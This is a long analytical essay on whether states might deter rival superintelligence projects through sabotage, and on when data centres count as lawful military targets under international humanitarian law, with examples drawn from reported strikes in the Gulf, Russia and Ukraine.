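Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects highly vulnerable to sabotage by states because the hardware is large and expensive, most companies have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Protecting all of this would take a lot of time and effort and make a company less competitive. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that sabotage would work, because A could rebuild what it had lost or continue training elsewhere. Mazarr thinks the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

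These writers are partly discussing different tasks. B might well manage to delay one leading project, which is a much smaller task than crippling a whole country's AI industry. But if A has several companies at about the same level, the second would soon reach the point at which B had stopped the first, and B would have to continue the sabotage. The MIRI researchers ask whether it could, since each attack would teach A to close another gap in its defences.

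Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argue that even a reliable saboteur might fail to deter anyone, in a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Giving up the programme would leave A about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Suppose sabotage would succeed seven times out of ten. A should then carry on, because it would have a three in ten chance of getting a superintelligence, and no chance if it gave up.

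The reply is that B should direct its threat at the most dangerous methods, above all recursion. A could then keep a slower programme as long as it avoided those methods, so it would have something to lose. This is the best repair to the theory yet offered, but it works only if A believes that B will leave the slower programme alone. If A expects sabotage whatever it does, it has a strong reason to hurry.

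Hendrycks and Khoja also see benefits if A presses on regardless, because A would have to spend on protection instead of research and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its "belligerent intentions". The diversion of money from research is a real benefit, but the refusal is doubtful evidence of A's intentions, because a government that has just heard a threat against its data centres would want to protect them even if its intentions were peaceful. B could easily mistake A's fear for aggression and respond with harsher sabotage, which would frighten A further.

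### Sabotage without war

In 2018 the first Trump administration's nuclear posture review said that the United States might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja cite nearly the same American policy as proof that vague threats can deter. But if that policy deters cyberattacks on power grids, it might also deter cyberattacks on training clusters, which must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work.

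Mazarr fears a different outcome, in which both sides believe the threats. The RAND commentary warned that each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The AI Frontiers critique explains how this might lead to an attack. State A expects state B to strike if B thinks A is close to success, so A considers striking first. B can follow the same reasoning and feels pressure to strike even earlier.

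Escalating in small steps should relieve some of that pressure, because B could begin with mild sabotage and give A time to talk before anything worse happened. Hendrycks and Khoja expect early acts to signal that A has crossed a line, but they also say that MAIM would work even if A could not identify the saboteur. It is difficult for sabotage to be both a message and anonymous. If A's training run fails for no apparent reason, its engineers will probably look for a bug, and its government will not know that anyone wants to negotiate. To send a message, B has to reveal itself, and A's government may then feel obliged to retaliate. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, but nobody knows whether a nuclear power would show the same restraint if its most valuable project were sabotaged.

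Hendrycks and Khoja accept that escalation is a serious risk. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They attribute the danger to superintelligence itself and think MAIM would reduce it.

Mazarr recommends almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and each would try to keep up with the other while making its own infrastructure harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience over slowing anyone down. The two schools therefore give governments opposite advice about protection, because Hendrycks and Khoja see a heavily protected project as a possible provocation, while Mazarr thinks protection removes the temptation to attack.

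Which advice is better depends largely on how fast AI can improve itself. If progress is gradual, B can catch up, and a well-protected data centre in A is just a sensible precaution. If AI could improve itself fast enough to give A an unbeatable lead within months, a secret and fortified project would frighten B most. Inspections would help in either case. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will accept them without the threat of sabotage, and so far governments have been in no hurry to do so. But fear of an accident, or of terrorists with a stolen model, could also lead governments to negotiate without threatening each other.

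### When sabotage would pay

A simple calculation shows how much depends on B's estimate of the danger. Let *p* be the chance that A's project ends in disaster for B, and *L* the loss that B would then suffer. Sabotage removes a share *r* of this risk. It also brings a chance *q* of escalation, which would cost B an amount *E*. Compared with doing nothing, sabotage pays if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *q* × *E*

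Suppose the disaster would do 100 units of harm and escalation 40, and let *p* be the probability of disaster without sabotage. Sabotage would halve that probability, since the rival could rebuild, and would have a one in five chance of causing escalation. The expected harm from escalation is 0.2 × 40, or 8. The expected benefit of sabotage is *p* × 100 × 0.5, or 50*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.16.

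If sabotage does harm of 8, B should hold back if its analysts put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, which makes the benefit 5, but go ahead if they put it at 25 per cent, which makes the benefit 12.5. Honest experts' estimates of the danger from superintelligence differ by far more than that. The numbers here are invented, and changing any of the other figures would greatly shift the probability at which sabotage becomes worthwhile.

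| Change to the example | Sabotage pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| A rebuilds quickly, so sabotage removes only a quarter of the risk | 0.32 |
| Escalation would be as bad as the disaster | 0.40 |
| A is very tolerant, so the chance of escalation is only 5 per cent | 0.04 |
| The disaster would be ten times as bad | 0.016 |

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will find the last row the most persuasive. With stakes that high, even a 2 per cent chance of disaster would justify sabotage. But the same arithmetic would justify sabotaging almost any large AI project, so A could use it against B's. It is also unreasonable to multiply the harm from the disaster by ten while keeping a modest figure for the harm from a conflict that might turn nuclear.

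Better intelligence would not necessarily settle whether B should sabotage A's project. Suppose that one in twenty of A's large training runs would end in disaster if B left them alone, and that B's spies recognise 80 per cent of the dangerous runs but also raise a false alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless ones. In a hundred runs they would correctly flag four and wrongly flag nine or ten. A flagged run would then have about a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster, so sabotage would be worthwhile even though most alarms were false. If only one run in fifty were dangerous, that chance would fall to about 14 per cent, and sabotage would not be worthwhile. B cannot find out which rate is right, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence and there is no record of how often such projects go wrong.

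The formula also compares sabotage only with doing nothing. If inspections could remove 30 per cent of the risk without any danger of escalation, sabotage would remove only 20 percentage points more, and the threshold would rise to 0.40. If sabotage drove A to rebuild in secret with fewer safeguards, it might not reduce the risk at all, in which case no value of *p* would justify it.

These figures include only B's own gains and losses. For sabotage to be legitimate, B would also have to count the losses of people in A whose bank or hospital stopped working. If those losses came to 5 units, the threshold would rise from 0.16 to 0.26. Sabotage may protect the people of A too if A is about to lose control of its system, but if A is about to overtake B, it harms them to preserve B's position. B's case is therefore much stronger when it fears an accident, although the legal test of imminence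 makes sabotage no easier to defend as self-defence in that situation.

### Enforcing an agreed halt

The best-known call to bomb a data centre was made in support of an international moratorium, not MAIM. In a 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, urged governments to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The full sentence, quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), refers to a country outside the moratorium that is building a large cluster of AI chips. The states ordering the strike would have given up such projects themselves, whereas under MAIM, B can sabotage A's project and continue its own.

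*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high when states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects and low under an agreed halt. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as medium in the first case and low in the second. The researchers behind these ratings openly favour a halt, and the low rating for war assumes that governments have already agreed to one. The paper's explanation of the risk of losing control is more convincing. Threats of sabotage address the fear that a rival will gain the upper hand. Even if the United States and China somehow removed that fear, their companies might still rush to build superintelligence for profit and lose control of it.

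The same researchers think that deterrence by sabotage could grow into arms control. Both depend on what they call breakout time, the time a country would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI in secret. Its rivals must be able to notice and react before it runs out. Governments could lengthen it by dismantling some of their chips and data centres, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922. They could also allow each other closer inspection, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by permitting reconnaissance flights. If both sides did this, the threat of sabotage would back up something very like an arms-control agreement.

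MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. These limits are a much clearer red line than an intelligence recursion, because inspectors could check them without guessing what a model might later do.

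A fixed limit would become too loose over time, however. According to the draft, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years, a run of roughly 4 × 10^22 operations could therefore match one that needed 10^24 at the start. The draft would therefore restrict research on algorithms, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Anthropic's disclosure has added to the worry. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on measuring computing power, because smaller clusters that nobody monitors might soon be enough to do harm. The danger is greater for treaties with looser limits than MIRI's, since a model that took 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 would still exceed MIRI's limit tenfold.

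*The Manhattan Trap* suggests that members might rarely have to use force. If leaders understood that a race endangered all of them, each would prefer restraint as long as the others held back too, and fear of the conflict that a race would cause might be enough to deter them from cheating. This is plausible for governments that share this view of the danger, but the government most likely to cheat is one that doesn't. It would be deterred only if its fear of the other members outweighed its confidence in its own engineers.

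Enforcement that states have agreed to has a better claim to legitimacy than sabotage by a single rival. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so threatening sabotage is self-defence. Rehman and the other RAND authors call the threat "unilateral and coercive". B would invite suspicion because it would judge the danger itself, keep most of the evidence secret and benefit from A's delay. Before acting, B could ease some of that suspicion by offering to accept the same limits and inspections that it demanded of A. If B refused to stop its own project, other governments could reasonably conclude that it wanted to win the race.

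A treaty would settle the rule before anyone broke it, and inspectors from several countries could examine the evidence. Members would also have agreed to enforcement against themselves. The draft is weaker on states that don't join. Its executive council would at first consist of the United States and China, the two countries with the largest AI industries, and they would decide how to treat states that had never accepted the ban. Its limit on training is also low by 2025 standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A smaller country that trained a similar model would be doing what American and Chinese companies had done openly a few years earlier.

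The draft offers such countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join. A coalition that had first made a generous offer and tried sanctions could defend a limited act of sabotage far more easily than one that had only issued an ultimatum. Its members would still need a legal basis for using force against a state that had not consented. The draft acknowledges that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist, so any state that sabotaged a rival's AI project today would be acting on its own judgement.

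## When a data centre is a lawful target in war

If State A and State B go to war, B's lawyers need to know what a particular data centre is doing for A's armed forces, and no longer have to forecast what A's training run will produce.

A data centre is a lawful target only if it is a military objective, as defined in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Objects are military objectives if they "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action" and if destroying, capturing or disabling them, in the circumstances at the time, "offers a definite military advantage". Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but states universally accept the definition as customary law.

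A site must meet both conditions, and the attacker must judge each site separately, as Michael Schmitt insists in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. B cannot declare A's whole AI sector a military objective and attack any site in it on that basis. A also cannot protect its clusters from attack just by calling them critical.

### Nature, location, use and purpose

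Unlike a fighter jet, which is a military objective by nature even when parked, an ordinary data centre has no inherent military character. Alcala and Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute, think its building and cooling equipment would qualify by nature only as an integral part of military infrastructure. The building and equipment would qualify by location mainly if they stood somewhere already important to the military, such as a base. For a commercial data centre, B's case will therefore nearly always depend on use or purpose.

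Use means what the site is doing now. The share of civilian work does not matter at this stage. In Schmitt's example, a power plant that supplies a military command post remains a target even if civilians consume nearly all its electricity. By the same reasoning, a data centre that spends 2 per cent of its capacity on A's military intelligence and the rest on food delivery contributes to military action.

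A data centre that is a lawful target because of its use becomes civilian again when that use ends and there is no good reason to expect it to resume. An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI model through the same cloud service. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in October 2025, according to Just Security. Leaving aside the Netherlands' neutrality, an attacker relying on intelligence from September could then have bombed a site that no longer did anything for the Israeli army.

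Purpose means intended future use. B does not have to wait for A's army to move into a data centre if B has reliable evidence that it will. This is the most easily abused part of the definition, because almost any large computer could one day be useful to an army.

B must also decide what counts as one object. If an AI campus has six buildings and the army uses one, the other five remain civilian. If the army uses any part of a building, most lawyers treat the whole building as a military objective. Schmitt is in a minority who would treat only the military part as the target if the attacker can identify it and hit it alone. An attacker using a drone can rarely do that in a hall full of servers.

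### Contribution and advantage

The threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual says the contribution need not be direct, but it must be real and not hypothetical. In their March analysis of the Gulf strikes for Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt count storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and powering military AI as effective contributions. They do not count storing personnel files on civilian employees with no military role, such as US Army Corps of Engineers park rangers.

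A definite advantage is harder to establish, because data centres are built so that the loss of one matters little. Klonowska and Schmitt say that hitting one of several centres with the same military data still gives a definite advantage, though a small one. Alcala and Nasu think the advantage might be too small to make the server a lawful target. For stored model weights, Alcala and Nasu have the better argument, since destroying one of several copies leaves the army as capable as before. Losing a computing cluster may still weaken the army badly if spare computing capacity is scarce.

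The advantage must also be military. Schmitt rules out economic and psychological gains and the general aim of pressing an enemy to give up. He acknowledges that one tribunal, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, made this limit less clear by suggesting that effective pressure to end a war is itself a military advantage. That reasoning would allow B to bomb even A's cinemas if doing so put effective pressure on A to end the war.

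### Doubt and military contracts

An attacking state will often be unsure what a data centre holds. Operators keep their customers' identities and workloads secret, and the building looks the same whether it serves an army or a retailer. In the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the object as civilian. The Pentagon's manual likewise requires commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective.

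The presumption cannot require certainty, because attackers rarely have it. Just Security lists four factors that affect how much doubt is tolerable: the value of the result, the chance of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty, and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. If B's analysts are fairly confident that a server hall is guiding missiles at B's cities tonight, B might reasonably strike the hall if it is isolated. The same confidence would be too little to justify slowing A's military paperwork by striking a site that also keeps a hospital network running.

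A cloud company's military contract does not by itself settle whether a particular data centre is a lawful target. In 2023 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were all suppliers under the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Amazon alone has more than 900 data centres in over 50 countries, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. If the contract were enough, an enemy of the United States could treat all of them as targets, including those that have never handled military data. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore look for military use of the particular site.

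Alcala and Nasu give contracts more weight, arguing that a contract for the military use of equipment can be a sufficient sign of the enemy's future intentions. The two positions are closer than they look if the contract identifies the equipment. B can learn a good deal about a particular hall from a lease that reserves it for A's air force, but almost nothing about any building from a framework agreement with the company's head office.

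### Hosting and training military models

The easiest site to classify is one running a model that A's forces use to choose targets. It contributes to military action now, and disabling it would disrupt A's operations. B still has to establish that this site runs the model and that A cannot switch to another site before the interruption makes any difference.

Armies complicate this by renting commercial models. Suppose A's forces use the same chatbot service as A's schools, and the provider sends each request to whichever data centre has room. B may still bomb only a data centre whose military work it can identify, and if requests move freely between thirty sites, losing one may not affect the army. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that delay matters in fast operations, so militaries often want their computing close to the fighting. A regional data centre is therefore more likely to run a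 military model than to store secrets, but that only gives B a reason to investigate the site.

A cluster that is training or updating a military model can also be a lawful target, just as a tank factory can be before its tanks reach the front. The Pentagon's manual says the military advantage from an attack need not be immediate. It must still be definite, which is doubtful if the model won't be ready for two years and nobody knows whether the war will last that long or whether the model will work.

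Klonowska and Schmitt hold that past training alone does not make a data centre a lawful target. The reason is practical as well as legal, since destroying the data centre does not weaken the model once A has moved the weights elsewhere. But the site can become a lawful target if A's army returns every month to retrain the model, because it is then in regular use and B can reasonably expect the army to use it again.

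The hardest case is a commercial cluster whose models A's army might adopt later. Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the army will use the site. Worst-case assumptions are not enough, nor is the mere possibility of converting the site to military use. On this view, a frontier developer's cluster remains civilian even though its next model would be very useful to the army. An army that adopts a finished model may run it somewhere else. The cluster that made it becomes a target only if the developer is also preparing military versions there, or if there is good evidence that it will.

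Alcala and Nasu go further, suggesting that servers with specific capabilities useful to the military could qualify even when the military is not using them. They also suggest that exceptionally powerful computers, such as the El Capitan supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, might offer an alternative source of computing for battlefield simulations. El Capitan has an obvious military role, but a company's training cluster may have comparable hardware without one. If hardware alone were enough, the world's largest AI sites would all be potential targets from the first day of a war. Alcala and Nasu say, however, that the site must still offer a definite advantage, which may be missing if the enemy has several alternatives, and that nobody should presume a data centre is targetable.

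Schmitt's standard is better for AI because general-purpose chips can be used for nearly anything, so their capacity is weak evidence of their owner's plans. Even under his standard, more sites can become targets as a war goes on. The US Navy's legal handbook says that civilian runways may become military objectives once an attacker has wrecked the military ones, because the enemy may need them at once. If B destroyed A's military clusters, the civilian clusters best able to replace them could become targets too. B would need evidence that A was turning to them, such as orders to requisition chips.

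### Sites that only earn money for the state

Suppose A's largest AI company does no military work but pays a lot of tax. The United States takes the broadest official view of when such a company's sites are lawful targets. Under its manual, objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" can be lawful targets, because the contribution need not be tied to a specific operation. The usual example is oil for export, because its revenue pays for the war.

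Most states and commentators reject the view that a business becomes a lawful target because its revenue helps fund a war. They consider the link between revenue and fighting too remote, since nearly every productive business in a country at war could be said to sustain the war. They also doubt that attacking such a business offers a definite military advantage, because what the army loses depends on markets, budgets and borrowing.

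The American position is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) that the United States does not treat every source of revenue as a target. A former Pentagon general counsel said that each extra link between an object and military action generally makes the military advantage of attacking it less certain. Biggerstaff's own test is whether the attacker can trace the money to military operations, and dependence on that money helps to prove the connection. Ukraine's security service has said that oil extraction and refining supply about 90 per cent of Russia's defence budget, so Biggerstaff thinks Ukraine might be able to make the case for some export sites, but he finds the attacks on such sites too close to call on public information.

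Strikes on refineries are easier to justify legally when the refineries fuel the army directly, because the argument doesn't have to rely on the revenue they earn. Noone (2025) likewise sees a clear legal difference between Ukraine's strikes on refineries and Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian heating and power.

An AI company contributes to a war much less directly than an oil port does. Customers pay for subscriptions, the company pays tax, and the government eventually spends some of its tax revenue on drones. Even on the American view, that connection is a weak justification for an attack unless the state depends unusually heavily on the company, and on the view of most other states it is no justification at all.

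The nearest precedent is Ukraine's campaign against Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. Ukrainian drones struck more than twenty of its warehouses between mid-July and late August. President Volodymyr Zelensky at first said that the warehouses supplied drone components and navigation equipment, which, if true, could have made them lawful targets. But he also called the campaign "long-range sanctions". Davit Khachatryan counters in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026) that sanctions apply to companies, while the law of targeting applies to objects. A warehouse does not become a military objective because of who owns it, or because it stocks electronics that a soldier might buy.

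Khachatryan warns that other governments could copy the argument, since every sanctions list already includes reasons why a company matters to the enemy's economy. AI companies would be particularly exposed, because governments already describe them as strategic assets. But a government calling a company its national AI champion is not evidence of what any of the company's buildings is used for.

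### The strikes on Amazon

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked Amazon's data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this is an admission that Iran did not know whether the data centres were military objectives, which an attacker must establish before striking.

Klonowska and Schmitt think it more likely that Iran acted on a suspicion of military use. That would be a better defence. Iran did not need to prove American use in particular, because it was also at war with the Emirates and Bahrain. If either country's forces had planned operations on those servers, the sites could have been lawful targets. Yet nobody has published evidence that any army used them. American rules on where contractors may keep military data make it unlikely that American forces used the servers for sensitive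 work, but do not rule it out.

Lawyers differ on how firmly to condemn the strikes. Moffett and Travers call them likely war crimes. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds only that the public record does not establish that the strikes were lawful. Just Security says they were unlawful if the sites were neither in military use nor almost certain to be. That appears to be true on the public evidence, so the two Emirati strikes were probably unlawful. Calling them war crimes is a bigger step because that depends on what individual commanders knew and intended, and outsiders can't see the intelligence they had. The Bahrain site needs a separate assessment, since Iran may have been aiming at something nearby.

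Iran's later threats are easier to judge. The test applies to individual buildings, so Iran could not satisfy it by naming companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Meta without identifying what any site was doing. Khachatryan's objection applies even more plainly here.

The attacks on Iranian data centres have received less scrutiny. Moffett and Travers write that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, but find too little information to decide whether the strikes were lawful. There is also too little information to judge the missile strike on Bank Sepah's centre six days later. If the centre's salary records covered only civilian staff, they resemble the park rangers' files. If they covered soldiers, the United States might argue that paying soldiers on time sustains an army, but states that reject the war-sustaining argument would probably want a closer link to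 the fighting.

### The Russian and Ukrainian justifications

Russia has made the kind of claim that, if true, could make a data centre a lawful target. Its defence ministry said that data centres belonging to Omega Telecom and Kyivstar gave Ukrainian forces high-speed internet, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). *Цифровой детокс* (Карпенко, 2026), published on the Russian state news site Vesti, adds data storage and mobile communications to the list of services. On 6 October the ministry named four more sites, including Parkovy and Ukrtelecom, as "used in the interests of the Ukrainian armed forces", in the words of *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026) by the state outlet Sputnik.

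Carrying military communications is an effective contribution to military action, and a big Ukrainian telecoms company very likely carries some. That makes Russia's claim plausible for some sites but doesn't prove it for any of them. The phrase "in the interests of" the armed forces could cover both a server that stores missile data and one that hosts a regiment's recruitment page. Russia would also have to explain what military advantage it expected from each strike, given that traffic could move to other networks.

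Some evidence suggests that Russia had another aim. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded that the strikes were meant to weaken Ukraine's economy as Russia looked for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). The ministry joked about a compulsory "digital detox". An economic motive does not make a strike unlawful if the site was a military objective, but it suggests that Russia may have chosen targets for the disruption they would cause and supplied the military reason afterwards. By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, which makes it harder to believe that it checked each one carefully.

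Ukraine's public case is weaker because it has not claimed that the data centres had a military use. Zelensky presented the first Yandex strike as retaliation and said that he could not give all the details, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Ukraine has made claims of military use about other targets. It told the Security Council that the Moscow refinery fuelled Russian tanks and aircraft, and it said that Wildberries handled drone parts.

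Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examined both governments' justifications in late October. According to Коледа (2026), in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*, they concluded that Ukraine's strikes may breach the law of armed conflict because Ukraine had not shown that the sites were in military use. That summary comes from a partisan Russian news agency with a motive to stress Ukraine's failings over Russia's, but its central point agrees with what Zelensky has said. However, the law does not oblige Ukraine to publish its intelligence, and a commander's decision is judged by what was reasonably known at the time. Ukraine might therefore have a good case that it has not made public.

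The table gives the best argument that outsiders could make for each strike, and what Ukraine would need to add.

| Site | Possible argument | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Sasovo | It occupies part of a machine-tool works that Britain sanctioned over its links to the arms industry | Proof that the works was still making military goods in the same building, or that the armed forces used the supercomputers |
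| Yandex, Kaluga | A data centre this large may have had military customers | Evidence that it did, and of what they ran there |
| Yandex, Vladimir | Russia's army could adopt language models trained there | Reliable evidence that the army would use the site |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | The AI hub would add to Russia's computing power | A planned military use, beyond the bank's own business |
| VKontakte, St Petersburg | Soldiers and officials use the network | Evidence that these servers supported operations |

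Sasovo is the most arguable case. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* describes the works as a former factory, which weakens the argument that the site was a lawful target. A separate workshop next door would not make the data centre a target. The supercomputers there trained models for Yandex's own products. On that evidence, they were commercial machines that an army might one day find useful, which makes them civilian under Schmitt's standard. Alcala and Nasu's approach might give Ukraine a stronger legal argument, particularly as Russia has few alternatives, but Ukraine has not invoked it.

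An effective strike on a data centre does not necessarily give the attacker a military advantage, because it can stop taxis and card payments without affecting the army. Even so, OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects armed forces to regard data centres as effective and legitimate strategic targets from now on. This is a believable forecast of what governments will do.

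### Responding in kind

Whether a Yandex building contributes to Russian military action depends on what happens inside it, and Russian attacks on data centres in Kyiv don't change that. Zelensky's argument does have moral appeal. Russia started the war and attacked Ukraine's data centres first, and Ukrainians could reasonably ask why they should respect rules that their enemy ignores.

The law of war has a doctrine of reprisal, under which a state may commit an otherwise unlawful act to make its enemy stop breaking the rules. But Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I prohibits reprisals against civilian objects. The Protocol binds both Russia and Ukraine, so neither can justify a strike on a civilian data centre as a response to the other's strikes.

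States outside the Protocol have slightly more legal room for reprisals. The United States disputes that customary law forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and the Red Cross has not asserted a complete customary ban. Even so, Just Security sets out strict conditions. The victim must first demand that the enemy stop, try other means, and give a warning with time to comply. The reprisal must then be proportionate, and only very senior leaders may authorise it. It must aim to make the enemy obey the law again, not just to punish. Ukraine's public explanation would be hard to reconcile with these conditions even without the Protocol, because Zelensky gave it only after the first strike.

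Iran is not a party, but its claim of reprisal would still fail because a state may take reprisals only against the state that committed the original breach. Iran therefore could not answer American or Israeli violations by burning a data centre in the Emirates. Reprisals are also open only to the victim of the breach. In July President Donald Trump threatened to destroy an Iranian bridge or power plant each time Iran shot at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Schmitt concluded that the United States could not call this a reprisal because it was not the victim of the attacks on shipping. He also concluded that each bridge or plant would have to qualify as a military objective in its own right.

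People who order such strikes may be prosecuted individually. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders and a former defence minister over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity infrastructure, according to the Star Tribune. No court has yet ruled on an attack on a data centre.

If A bombs B's training cluster, B may bomb A's in return, even out of anger, provided that A's cluster is itself a military objective and the strike meets the other rules. B's president may even publicly call the strike revenge, though B's lawyers would much prefer that the president cite the cluster's military use, such as its role in running a targeting model.

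## Civilian users of a military target

Suppose B has good evidence that a data centre in A runs a targeting model for A's army. The building is then a military objective. Most of its customers may still be shops, clinics and schools, and the law of armed conflict limits the harm B may do to them.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the specific military gain the attacker expects. A separate rule on precautions requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid that harm, or at least reduce it. Both rules are customary law, so they also bind states that have not joined Additional Protocol I.

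Lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. If B had good reason to think a building was empty and a repair crew died inside, the deaths alone do not make the strike unlawful. A strike is unlawful if B expected dozens of deaths for a trivial gain, even if everyone escaped. The law does not specify how many deaths a given military gain can justify, so honest commanders can easily disagree about cases between these extremes.

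### Two views of a shared building

When an army uses part of a building and civilians use the rest, states disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian part when assessing proportionality. Just Security describes the American and Israeli view as treating the whole building as a military objective, at least if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the others. On that view, civilian servers in the hall are not civilian objects, and B can leave their destruction out of its calculation. B must still count harm to the staff in the hall, the people living nearby and the buildings next door.

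The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that B must weigh the harm to the civilian part as well. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the conflict in the Middle East, this includes "the impact on the civilian use of the object". Just Security interprets the ICRC's approach as covering any servers that the attacker can identify as purely civilian.

The American and Israeli view follows from the law's two categories. If every object is either military or civilian, nothing fixed to a military building can be a separate civilian object. The view also gives armies less reason to hide among civilians. But it has an odd result in a data centre, because an army that installed one server in a hall of 10,000 would remove the other 9,999 from the proportionality calculation.

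The ICRC's view avoids that result but requires knowledge that attackers often lack. In *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?* ("Which server may I attack?") (Sävland, 2026), a Swedish army captain imagines a brigade that traces an enemy service to a commercial cloud. The computing can move between physical machines that also carry civilian services, so the brigade does not know whether it has found one server, several or a whole data centre. A machine might process radar data one day and school timetables the next, so few servers would be purely civilian, and a rule that protected only those would protect very little. It makes more sense to weigh the services that civilians would lose, as the ICRC's wording allows, because these do not depend on which machine runs them.

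### A hall of 10,000 servers

Suppose a data hall in state A holds 10,000 servers. A's army rents 300 of them to sort drone footage. The other 9,700 serve civilian customers, including a payments company and a hospital group that keeps patient records there. The army has a copy of its system at a second site and could resume work there within six hours. State B is considering a missile strike that would burn down the hall.

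| Expected result | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the hall die or suffer injuries | Counts | Counts |
| Fire spreads to nearby homes | Counts | Counts |
| Patients die because doctors cannot see their records | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| The 9,700 civilian servers burn | Does not count | Counts, as far as B can identify them |
| People cannot pay by card for a week | Does not count by itself | Arguably counts if people depend on it for essentials |

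Under the American and Israeli view, the loss of 97 per cent of the hardware therefore does not count. The two views differ greatly on property damage but not on deaths and injuries, which would normally weigh most.

The army's backup reduces what B can gain from the strike. If A had no second site and needed 30 days to rebuild, its army would lose the system for all of that time. With the backup, the army loses it for six hours, less than a hundredth as long. The military value doesn't shrink in exact proportion, since losing the system for six hours on the night of an offensive could matter more than losing it for a quiet month. On an ordinary day, though, B would be burning a large civilian facility to briefly delay the sorting of footage.

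UNIDIR says that lawyers must ignore backup when they assess whether destroying a data centre offers a definite military advantage. That concerns the earlier question of whether the hall is a military objective. B cannot sensibly ignore backup when judging proportionality, because it has to compare the harm with the advantage it actually expects. B could increase the advantage by striking both sites, but it would then also have to count the civilians who depend on the second.

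The hospitals matter under both views because the law also counts indirect harm. Suppose the fire destroys the records and a patient dies because a doctor cannot see that they are allergic to a drug. The death counts as expected harm if the strike caused it and B could reasonably have foreseen it. Harm can also spread from one service to another. The ICRC gives the example of a power failure that stops the water supply, on which hospitals depend. Moffet and Travers add that data centres may run software for water supply and desalination, a concern in the Gulf. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, warns that damage to connected systems can cross borders, so some of the patients may be in countries outside the war.

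B may not know that the hospitals are customers, and it is responsible only for harm it could foresee. But it must make a reasonable effort to find out, and it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable if the hospitals' websites named their cloud provider and region.

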